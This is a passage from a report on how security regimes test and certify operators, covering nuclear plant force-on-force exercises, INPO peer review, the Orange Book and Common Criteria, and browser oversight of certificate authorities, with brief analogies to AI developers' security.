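| The guards stop the attackers before they reach either pump | Effective |
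| The attackers "destroy" one pump, but the guards save the other | Marginal |
| The attackers "destroy" both pumps | Ineffective |
| Something goes wrong with the exercise and nobody can tell who won | Indeterminate |

If an exercise reveals a serious weakness, the owner takes temporary measures, then works on a lasting repair. An ineffective exercise also counts as a finding against the plant. However, the NRC gave every such finding from 2018 to 2025 its lowest grade, green, which means "very low security significance". A green finding has no further consequences once the owner has fixed the problem.

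That grade is surprisingly mild, since the same defeat in a real attack could have damaged the reactor core. The NRC can fine owners and order a plant to shut down, but in these cases the main penalty was the cost of the repair.

### Nearly half the plants lost

NRC began regular exercises in 1991 and, before September 2001, tested each plant about once every eight years. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that at 27 of them (47%) the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. Lyman directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised NRC.

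The guards lost despite several advantages. Plants typically had six months' notice, according to the Committee to Bridge the Gap's *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*. GAO's 2003 review found that some plants used more guards than on a normal day, and that some attackers carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics. The attackers often included guards from the same plant, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* acknowledges. But inspectors had studied each plant and chosen attacks to expose its weaknesses, which a real attacker might not have managed. The 47% figure therefore shows that many approved security plans did not work, but it is not an estimate of how often terrorists would have succeeded.

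The NRC cancelled the exercises in the summer of 1998, which Lyman blames on pressure from an embarrassed industry. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the exercises, filed a formal dissent. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* quotes his warning that the NRC had no other counter-terrorism inspection programme. The NRC resumed the exercises after the dispute reached the press.

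The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman says NRC was about to accept the proposal when the September 2001 attacks made doing so politically impossible.

Exercises stopped while guards were on high alert, resumed as a pilot in February 2003 and became regular evaluated inspections again in November 2004, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The 2005 energy law, which also made the grid standards mandatory, required exercises at least every three years and required NRC to limit conflicts of interest.

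### Guards and attackers from the same company

The new programme had a conflict of interest from the start. To replace the old mixture of attackers with a single trained team, the industry hired Wackenhut, a security company. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's plants, so its attackers would often face its own guards. If the attackers won, they could embarrass their employer and perhaps lose it a client. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* discusses the perceived conflict.

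NRC required the company to keep the two groups separate, set standards for the attackers' skills and fitness, and had military advisers evaluate their performance. The industry still manages the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute runs one team, and two power companies, Entergy and NextEra, run another. NRC's precautions make it harder for attackers to lose on purpose, but they depend on NRC designing the attacks and supervising them closely.

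### Better results, with some limits

Lochbaum reports in *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* that guards succeeded in 98% of that year's exercises. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one uranium factory, and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It rated eight exercises ineffective in total between 2018 and 2025. Lyman estimates that about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year.

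This is a large improvement on 47%, especially since NRC had made the defined attacker stronger. The figures are not fully comparable, because NRC also changed the mock attackers, equipment and scoring. Even so, the payment card, power grid and defence regimes have no published record of simulated attacks close to this one.

Passing is weaker evidence about an individual plant. A plant with a one-in-five chance of losing each attack would still win a single exercise 80% of the time and two in a row 64% of the time. The public reports also don't name the plants that lost.

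The exercises find problems that a document audit would miss. NRC staff reported in 2026 that they were still finding weaknesses that did not show up in security plans, even at plants they had tested several times. Some guards, for instance, needed to move and identify targets more carefully to avoid shooting each other. The guards occasionally lose, and Lochbaum points out that people might doubt whether the exercises were a real test if the guards always won.

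Plants have more trouble with computer security. NRC completed 26 cybersecurity inspections at power plants in 2025 and recorded 41 findings, two-thirds of the total for all security inspections at those plants. NRC expects the number of findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature. It has also decided to inspect every three years instead of every two, although its staff warned that this could delay finding weaknesses that owners miss.

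### Plants take over their own tests

In May 2025 President Trump ordered NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules. That July the Nuclear Energy Institute asked NRC to stop running force-on-force exercises and let plants run them.

In January 2026 NRC cut the exercises it ran at each plant from two every three years to one, and added a closer inspection of an exercise that the plant ran itself. A month later its staff proposed a compromise in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). NRC would go back to running two exercises per inspection but let owners write the detailed scenarios, subject to approval. It would stop rating exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and a plant's defeat would no longer count as a finding in itself. The staff also planned to use an industry-designed scoring system to limit how many of the attacker's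 capabilities an exercise could combine. King, NRC's executive director for operations, wanted scenarios that a private guard force could reasonably defend against. The argument about what the industry can manage, which used to be about how to define the attacker, was now about how to design the test.

The commissioners went further on 2 April 2026, when they decided to keep only one NRC-run exercise per inspection until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). After that, NRC will stop running exercises and instead observe one that the plant conducts. This is close to what the industry had proposed before September 2001. Lyman considers the change legally dubious, because the 2005 law requires NRC itself to conduct evaluations that include force-on-force exercises.

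Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that owners know their plants best and can make the exercises more realistic. He also said that dropping the ratings would encourage both sides to learn instead of worrying about who won. The NRC would still choose the target.

Groom has a point about learning, since guards who fear a bad rating may be less willing to try something new or admit a mistake. But the same exercise can't serve equally well as training and as a test of a plant's security. NRC had guarded against conflicts of interest by using independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios it wrote itself. Its staff noted that it used none of these when it observed a plant's own exercise. Without formal ratings, the annual report to Congress will also no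 longer include the figures that showed how much plants had improved. Who runs the test would matter just as much for AI developers, and Mitch and colleagues suggest independent government penetration testing for them.

In June NRC proposed wider changes in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and could rely partly on the police, or entirely on them if NRC approved. They would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to join a full exercise once every three years instead of every year. NRC would keep the design basis threat. It estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry and the agency $45 million to $52 million a year.

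NRC (2026) argues that its old prescriptive rules reflect past threats and technology, and that owners could now choose better methods. For example, a modern sensor may detect an intruder better than a guard relying on floodlights. This is a good reason to allow the sensor but doesn't explain why guards need less practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the proposal a way to save owners money.

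NRC also wants to judge plants by whether they prevent a radiation release above a set dose, instead of whether they prevent serious core damage. Lyman objects that NRC might then not count an attack as sabotage even if it caused a meltdown as bad as Three Mile Island's.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979, after the March accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve how they ran their reactors. INPO deals mainly with safety and reliability, not armed guards, but it is one of the best-known examples of an industry policing itself.

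The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all nuclear companies. Chemical companies faced a similar problem after Bhopal, but they let members assess themselves, whereas INPO sends inspectors.

Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other power companies spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, interview them and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it discloses them at a private annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers whose own businesses could suffer if that plant has an accident.

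Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor INPO grades. The power companies jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Members would have to help pay for an accident at another member's badly run plant, so they have a reason to want strict inspections, unlike a shop that pays for its own payment card scan.

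Peer pressure has limits. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the plant's owner did too little in response. In March 1987 NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on NRC, because companies that ignored their peers knew the regulator could step in.

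American reactors became much more reliable in the years after INPO's founding, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Most of INPO's early members were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing their methods to engineers from other companies. An association of AI developers would lack that advantage.

Secrecy made those visits more useful. Plant staff could admit mistakes to INPO without worrying that a newspaper or an opposing lawyer would read about them. But people living near a plant couldn't find out its grade, and outside researchers couldn't check whether INPO was strict enough. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued NRC for its copies of INPO's reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that NRC could keep them secret, partly because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and might stop if NRC released them.

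## Government ratings for secure computers: the Orange Book and the Common Criteria

In 1983 the US Department of Defense began rating the security of commercial computers under the Orange Book. The top class was for machines that could keep secrets from skilled and hostile users. Vendors did not have to seek a rating. Most of those that did settled for the lower classes, and building for the top class usually made little commercial sense.

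The military's problem dates from the late 1960s, when many people began to share one computer. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo but occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. By 1970 it wanted a computer that could plan both kinds of flight while people without security clearances were logged in. An expert panel had just advised DoD that existing technology could not do this safely.

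*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Department of Defense (DoD), after funding a decade of research, stopped commissioning secure computers and decided to publish criteria for rating commercial ones. In 1981 DoD set up a centre for this at the National Security Agency (NSA). It issued the criteria in August 1983 and revised them in December 1985. Their official title was *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, but they became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover.

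### From D to A1

| Class | Main requirement, roughly | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | Not counted |
| C1 | Users log in and can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, with a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a more orderly design | 6 |
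| B3 | A small core, open to thorough analysis, that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | Proof that the design follows the policy | 4 |

The counts come from adding up Lipner's yearly figures, which include some products more than once.

IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on the company's mainframes, illustrates how specific the C2 requirements were. A draft of the criteria had named RACF as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 it got only C1. People at the time attributed this to one gap: RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought closing the gap would slow the machine too much. A competing product closed it and got C2.

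The B classes dealt with the harder problem of programs that leak secrets their users are allowed to read. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a program that an enemy has tampered with. On a C2 system, the program can do whatever the officer can, so it may copy a secret file into one that everybody can read. A B1 system labels both files and blocks the program from writing secret material into the less secret one, even if the officer owns both. For higher ratings, vendors also had to look for covert channels, which leak information through side effects. For example, if opening a shared file stops other users from changing it, a program can send a message one bit at a time by opening the file or leaving it alone.

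For an A1 rating, the maker also had to show, partly by mathematical proof, that the detailed design obeyed the security policy. The proof did not cover the program's code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, specialists in automated proof, objected that a verified design should not be trusted until someone shows that the running program follows it. Peter Neumann, who worked on such proofs at the research institute SRI, thought that finding design flaws brought the quickest benefit, because a bad design is insecure even if the code implements it perfectly.

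Proving the code as well would have been a huge job. One early project suggested that a specialist could verify two to six lines a day. At four lines a day, a 50,000-line program would take one person about 50 years. Probably fewer than 200 people had the skill to do this work.

### Free evaluations and long arguments

The centre's evaluators came from government and government-funded research organisations and charged vendors nothing. Unlike the companies that scan online shops, they had no clients to lose by being strict, but they also had little reason to work quickly.

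Vendors who had helped shape the criteria thought they knew how to pass, but many were wrong. For instance, C2 required controls on "named objects", but it was unclear whether these included the channels that programs use to exchange messages. The Orange Book presumably meant something specific, but people who had not written it had to apply it. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant".

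Evaluators also wanted detailed design documents, even for the C2 and B1 ratings, where the Orange Book required very little. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were no use to the engineers building the product.

### Why so few reached the top

DoD had expected vendors to start at C2 and work up to higher ratings. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. They were Multics, a system for shared computers, and Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to reach A1.

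Evaluation for the highest ratings was slow. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, got its A1 rating in 1991, seven years after work began and after five years of evaluation. A rating also applied only to a particular version, so a vendor that improved its product generally had to return to the evaluators. By the time a highly rated system went on sale, it was expensive and looked dated compared with unrated competitors. Government buyers often asked for strong security in their invitations to bid and then weakened the requirement.

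Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. If a secure version of a product costs an extra $20 million to develop, that adds about $670,000 to the price of each copy over 30 sales, but less than $7,000 over 3,000 sales. Few customers will pay the higher price, so the vendor never sells enough copies to reach the lower one. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company dropped the proofs.

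The products were also awkward to use. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military messages, which found a system with strict labels almost unusable. Such a system could not distinguish a user who read a secret message and sent an unclassified reply from one who was leaking a secret. Designers therefore had to let certain programs break the rules, and each exception weakened the security guarantee. Commercial customers had no use for the labels because their staff did not hold clearances.

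### Digital's secure VAX

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s building a security kernel meant to earn an A1 rating. The kernel was a controlling program of about 50,000 lines for the company's VAX computers. It would have let one machine run several operating systems at once and keep their data separate. Digital's engineers conceived it in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. Outside users began full tests in late 1989, and the team was confident it would get the rating.

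Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 because the market was insufficient, according to Lipner, the manager who made the decision. By his account, the VAX model the kernel ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting office computers, and test users complained. Customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. Digital could have fixed the technical problems, but Lipner did not believe sales would ever repay the cost.

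Some of the engineers disagreed and thought there were enough buyers. Lipner had an interest in showing that the project he cancelled was hopeless, but SCOMP's sales suggest that he was right. Cheap computers had also weakened the case for such systems, because an office could give each person one machine for secrets and another for everything else. In 1991 the National Academies wrote that high development costs and a small perceived market made secure systems look risky to vendors.

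### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a government committee ordered agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the order largely worked. Most vendors had their standard operating systems rated, so an agency would have struggled to buy one without a C2 evaluation. The centre completed 30 evaluations of all classes in the nine years to 1992 and 46 in the next six. Many products missed the 1992 deadline, as the busiest year for evaluations was 1994.

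The order was much easier to obey than one for A1 would have been, because vendors could add the C2 features to products they already sold to everyone. It is doubtful that the rating made agencies safer. At a later National Academies workshop, one panelist said of C2 that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT held a C2 rating that applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled, so it did not cover the networked computers that most agencies wanted.

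Lipner gives the Orange Book some credit for making vendors take security seriously, and notes that the C2 features are now common, though vendors might have added them anyway. He concludes that the harm, including years of research on features nobody used, outweighed the good. Meushaw and Simard report in *NetTop Eight Years Later* that the NSA's most senior advisory board warned in 1999 of a serious and growing problem in protecting the government's most sensitive systems.

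### The Common Criteria

The American centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s the governments agreed on a joint replacement, the Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries ran evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. Countries generally accept each other's certificates only for fairly shallow evaluations or for product types with an agreed profile, though groups of European countries have agreed to accept more among themselves.

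The Common Criteria also separated what a product does from how thoroughly somebody has checked it. Under the Orange Book, a simple device could not get a high rating without all the functions of a military operating system. Under the new scheme, the vendor writes a security target, which states which threats the product counters and in what environment. A laboratory then checks those claims, and can examine even a simple product very closely. Stephen Walker, who had led DoD's work on computer security, disliked the change. He thought an ordinary buyer could understand a single class, and expected people to get hurt once vendors could pick and choose.

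### What an assurance level measures

Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, set how deeply the laboratory checks a product. At EAL1 the laboratory mostly tests whether the product works as its documents describe. At EAL4 it also studies the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor has to supply formal proofs. A higher level means more evidence for the vendor's claims, but those claims may be modest.

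Windows 2000 is the usual example. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for it in 2002, against a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The evaluators checked quite closely whether Windows could handle casual misuse. A buyer who saw only "EAL4" could easily miss that the certificate was no evidence that Windows would withstand a determined hacker.

The Common Criteria have another scale, from 1 to 5, that does concern attackers. Evaluators place an attack on it by adding up points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires. Each assurance level requires a minimum level on this scale, and a vendor can ask for a higher one. This scale is much closer to RAND's security levels for model weights than the assurance levels are.

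### Laboratories that vendors choose and pay

Government staff no longer do the testing. Instead, the vendor chooses and pays a licensed commercial laboratory. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that this gives the vendor a reason to choose a laboratory that asks few questions. A government body is supposed to prevent this by reviewing the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, and it can revoke a bad laboratory's licence. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson knew of no case in which a government body had revoked one. Laboratories with high standards complained to them about losing business.

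They had seen the results in payment terminals, where shoppers type their PINs. The rules required a terminal to detect or resist any attempt to attach a PIN-recording device. One model, the Ingenico i3300, had a compartment at the back big enough to hide one. A criminal needed only to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted, and criminals were already doing something similar.

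The vendor advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. But nobody would tell the researchers which laboratory had evaluated it, and they could not get the report, although the laboratory's name and the report should both be public. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had ever certified it. The British banks' association, which ran the arrangement, called such terminals "evaluated", and few shopkeepers would have noticed the difference between that and "certified". The terminal is therefore poor evidence about the full Common Criteria process, but better evidence of what a laboratory may let through when nobody reviews its work.

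Murdoch and colleagues add that certificates could harm bank customers who had no part in choosing them. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank might cite its equipment's certification as evidence that the customer was careless or lying, and then refuse to disclose the report.

### A certified box with uncertified software

The IBM 4758, a device in which banks kept their encryption keys, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a separate American standard for encryption equipment. To protect against physical attack, it had layers of tamper-detecting wire mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The evaluation covered the hardware and its core software, but not the program that controlled what users could do with the keys.

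In 2001 Bond found a way around all the physical protection. The device let a user take out a bank's 112-bit keys only after encrypting them with another 112-bit key, which nobody was supposed to know in full. It also supported older 56-bit keys, which a computer could find by trying every possibility. A 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the software did not check that the halves belonged together. The attack went as follows:

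1. Have the device create two 56-bit keys, and find both by trial and error, which took about two days.
2. Join them into one 112-bit key, which the device accepts as strong even though the attacker knows it.
3. Tell the device to export the bank's keys encrypted with this key, then decrypt them.

The certificate covered too little, much as at Heartland. The panel that advised DoD on shared computers had warned in 1970 against combining certified and uncertified parts. It also recommended inspecting each system where it was installed, and again from time to time. The Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria all covered the product's design and left those inspections to others. An AI developer could likewise buy certified chips and put them in a badly run data centre.

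### Certified chips with weak keys

The 2017 Infineon case, known as ROCA, reflects worse on the Common Criteria because these chips had genuine certificates, some at EAL5 with extra requirements. Infineon, a German company, made chips used in identity cards, laptops and login devices around the world. Many of the chips created their own RSA keys, which are secure only if nobody can work out which two large prime numbers the chip multiplied together. To save time, Infineon's software picked the primes from a restricted family with a recognisable pattern.

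A team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the pattern by studying keys that the chips had produced. They estimated that breaking a common 2048-bit key would cost at most tens of thousands of dollars in computing time. A spy agency could easily afford that, although it would be too much to spend on robbing an ordinary person. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards until their holders updated them.

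The software had been in use since at least 2012. Evaluators with privileged access to the product had missed a flaw that outsiders could detect from its output. Their detailed checks presumably removed many other faults, but finding this one depended on somebody thinking to ask how the primes were chosen.

### Fixed profiles and smartcards

To stop vendors from choosing convenient claims, governments have written protection profiles, which set fixed requirements and tests for each type of product, such as firewalls. Two laboratories testing the same product should then reach much the same result, and buyers can compare products. According to Lipner, members of the scheme had concluded that detailed examinations with heavy design documentation brought no benefit, since evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme replaced broad evaluations of operating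 systems with narrow tests of particular features. These tests cost less and give more consistent results, but the scheme no longer tries to certify, as the Orange Book did, that a whole system can withstand an expert attacker.

Smartcards are the best argument for keeping that aim. Many bank cards and passports contain chips certified against the highest level on the attacker scale. Specialist laboratories try to extract the keys by measuring the chip's power use, disturbing it with lasers or taking it apart, and they update their list of attacks as new ones appear. Criminals have mostly found it easier to bypass the chip, for instance by stealing a PIN and copying the magnetic stripe. The chips' designers deserve some of the credit, since they had their own reasons to make them strong, and ROCA showed that even smartcards can fail badly. Still, these laboratories test products as a real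 adversary would, which few of the card industry's other assessors do.

The European Union built on this experience in its own scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. EUCC uses the Common Criteria but has only two levels, "substantial" and "high", defined by the attacker scale instead of the EAL numbers. For "high", a product must withstand up-to-date attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and a national authority issues the certificate or supervises the body that does. Certificates last up to five years, during which vendors must look for new vulnerabilities and deal with them. These rules correct the older schemes' confusing levels and their neglect of products after certification. Vendors still choose and pay the laboratory, and the scheme is voluntary unless another law or a customer requires it.

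### What the top class needed

Smartcard makers had advantages that Digital and Honeywell lacked. Card networks and governments would not accept an uncertified chip, so the maker of a certified one could count on sales. More than 1.3 billion payment cards with chips were in circulation by 2012, so the cost of evaluation per card was very small. The chip also does only a few simple things, so a laboratory can examine all of it. Customers do not have to change how they work to use it.

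For A1 systems to sell, DoD would have had to commit in advance to buying many of them and stop its agencies from waiving the requirement when a cheaper machine came along. It would also have needed evaluators who could keep up with new versions, and export rules that let vendors sell to allies. Even then, the products would have had to fit the way people shared messages. DoD controlled most of these conditions, but it left vendors to bear the risk of too little demand. The draft SL5 standard for model weights has a similar problem, since only a handful of frontier developers would need equipment built to resist the most capable states.

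## Website certificates: browsers as enforcers

Government buyers often waived the security ratings that the Orange Book had created for them. The handful of companies that make web browsers are stricter about website certificates. When they stop accepting a company's certificates, that company effectively can't stay in the business of public website certificates.

### What a certificate authority does

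Someone who types a bank's address into a browser needs to know that the computer that answers belongs to the bank, and not to an impostor who controls the Wi-Fi. The bank's site proves its identity with a certificate, a small file that links its web address to a public key. Only the bank holds the matching private key. Anyone could make such a file, so browsers accept one only if a company they recognise, called a certificate authority, has signed it. The process works roughly as follows:

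1. The bank creates the two keys and sends the public one to an authority.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the address, for instance by asking it to put a code on the site.
3. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key.
4. The visitor's browser checks the signature before it loads the page.

*Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the chain of signatures behind a website's certificate. The authority's main key, the root, signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs the websites' certificates. The browser comes with a list of accepted roots. *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* (Jxck, 2026) explains that authorities create their keys inside tamper-resistant hardware at a formal "key ceremony", where participants watch each other follow a set procedure.

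Browsers enforce standards on certificate authorities because any authority can sign a certificate for any address. A thief who controls one authority's key can pose as a bank that has never dealt with that authority. Suppose a browser accepts 100 authorities and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one serious failure that year is about 63%, and every website is exposed to that risk.

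### Who writes the rules and who checks

Authorities and browser makers write the common requirements in the CA/Browser Forum, founded in 2005. The requirements cover matters such as how to verify an applicant, how long a certificate may last and how soon an authority must revoke a faulty one. A new rule needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and more than half of the browser makers'. The Forum can't punish anyone who breaks the rules.

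Accountants audit each authority every year, usually under a Canadian-run programme called WebTrust or a European equivalent. In WebTrust's sample report, the auditor describes each test and its result. WebTrust (2024) told the Forum that browser makers had helped add advice to its guide for auditors on using software to search certificate databases. But the authority still chooses and pays the auditor.

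Some auditors were not very independent. In 2014 India's National Informatics Centre issued certificates without the website owners' consent. CASC (2014), a trade group of certificate authorities, found that the centre belonged to the same government department as the regulator that approved its auditor. The auditor had called the Indian guidelines "equivalent to WebTrust 1.0", but gave too little detail for CASC to agree.

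Each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to accept, much as a card network decides who may take its cards. A browser maker can also reject an auditor. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office in 2016, after the office had audited WoSign, a Chinese authority that backdated certificates.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority whose certificates protected ordinary websites and government services such as vehicle registration. It had passed its audits, but in 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes what the security company Fox-IT found when it investigated.

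To reach the servers that signed DigiNotar's certificates, an employee had to get through several electronic doors, then pass a hand scanner and enter a PIN. The intruder broke in over the network, through one of DigiNotar's public web servers, on 17 June. An earlier investigation had traced a break-in on one of these servers to a known software flaw. The intruder then moved through the office network and reached the signing servers on 1 July. A firewall was supposed to keep these parts of the network separate, but its 156 rules included many exceptions. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge* adds that the most critical servers had easily guessed passwords and that some servers lacked antivirus software.

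Someone who controlled a DigiNotar server could sign a certificate only if an employee had activated the signing key with a smartcard and a PIN. However, some servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, so their keys must already have been active. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had used most of the cards.

The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that issued the certificates and somebody had tampered with the logs. A routine check that had been out of order started working again on 19 July and revealed some of the false certificates. DigiNotar revoked the ones it found, hired a security firm and thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites.

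Someone then used that certificate to intercept Google traffic in Iran. Investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, from the requests browsers had sent to DigiNotar to check whether the certificate was still valid. The number of people affected is uncertain, since many users can share an address and one user can have several. The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning that Chrome had shown him. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, so a false certificate for another company's site might have gone unnoticed for longer.

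Most browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within about a week, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, just over three weeks after the Gmail user's post. The case is a good argument for adversary tests. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a hand scanner works, but someone probably has to attempt a break-in to find a route from the web server to the signing servers.

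### Certificate Transparency

After the DigiNotar breach, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of searchable public logs. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed and dated receipt, and the authority usually puts the receipts into the certificate. Chrome has required receipts for all new public certificates since April 2018. An attacker therefore has to get a fraudulent certificate logged before Chrome will accept it, which lets the site's real owner find it.

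The logs are append-only, meaning their operators can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones. Software combines the entries in pairs to make short fingerprints, then combines those fingerprints in pairs, and continues until only one remains. Changing an old entry would change the final fingerprint, so anyone who had saved the earlier one could detect the change. The operator can also prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one by supplying only about 30 fingerprints, because halving a billion about 30 times leaves one.

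The logs make it more likely that someone catches an authority breaking the rules. Part of the checking now happens all year round, and many of the people who do it don't depend on the authority for their income. But the logs don't show which certificates are bad, so someone has to read them and know which certificates the site's owner ordered.

### Symantec and staged withdrawal

Symantec was one of the largest authorities, and Google estimated that it had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in early 2015. That September, Google found in the logs that Symantec's subsidiary Thawte had issued a google.com certificate that Google had never ordered. Symantec said employees had created it during testing, and first reported 23 test certificates of this kind. After Google found more in the logs, Symantec searched again and counted 164 for 76 existing domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered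 domains.

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more than 100 other improper certificates by searching the logs. Many came from a Korean company that Symantec allowed to verify applicants on its behalf, and audits had not stopped any of this. Symantec counted 127 certificates that it knew were faulty, while Google said it could no longer rely on the checks behind at least 30,000, because poorly supervised partners had handled them.

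Google withdrew trust from Symantec in stages because dropping it as quickly as DigiNotar would have made Chrome show warnings on a large part of the web. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it stopped accepting the rest. Website owners had more than a year to find another supplier. Even so, Mozilla postponed the last stage of its own withdrawal because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had not switched.

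Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, in 2017 for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert, a much better outcome than bankruptcy. The harm was also less serious, since nobody is known to have used Symantec's test certificates to spy on people. But large authorities do seem to get more lenient treatment. In March 2011 an intruder obtained nine false certificates through a partner of Comodo, another large authority, and browser makers kept accepting Comodo's certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder at DigiNotar had left the same signature as the intruder at Comodo. Comodo had reported its breach quickly, which was a good reason to treat it better than DigiNotar, but removing it would also have disrupted many more websites.

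### Entrust

Browser makers dropped Entrust in 2024, though it had no known break-in. It had repeatedly broken the Forum's rules, promised to improve and then made similar mistakes. That spring it was slow to revoke thousands of certificates that lacked a required piece of information, partly because replacing them would inconvenience customers. The missing information was of little use to an attacker, but browser makers cared more about the delay, because an authority that is slow to replace certificates over a small fault may also hesitate in an emergency.

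Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced the decision in June and later set 12 November as the start of blocking. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's older certificates until they expired and rejected only new ones. It used the dates on the certificates' log receipts to tell old from new, because an authority can't backdate a receipt from an independent log the way WoSign backdated its certificates.

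This is gentler on websites than the Symantec plan, because owners don't have to change supplier until their next renewal. It is suitable only when the old certificates are probably sound. In January 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, the renamed certificate business of Comodo. Google used the same method later that year against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google also lets administrators simulate such a withdrawal before it happens.

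### A private key that was the number 4

On 30 April 2025 eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, held a ceremony to create new intermediate keys. Some customers wanted their keys held in the United States or Europe, so staff rehearsed encrypting the keys for export and importing them again. According to the company's account, quoted in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026), a flaw in the script produced a second set of keys with the same labels, and staff used that set by mistake.

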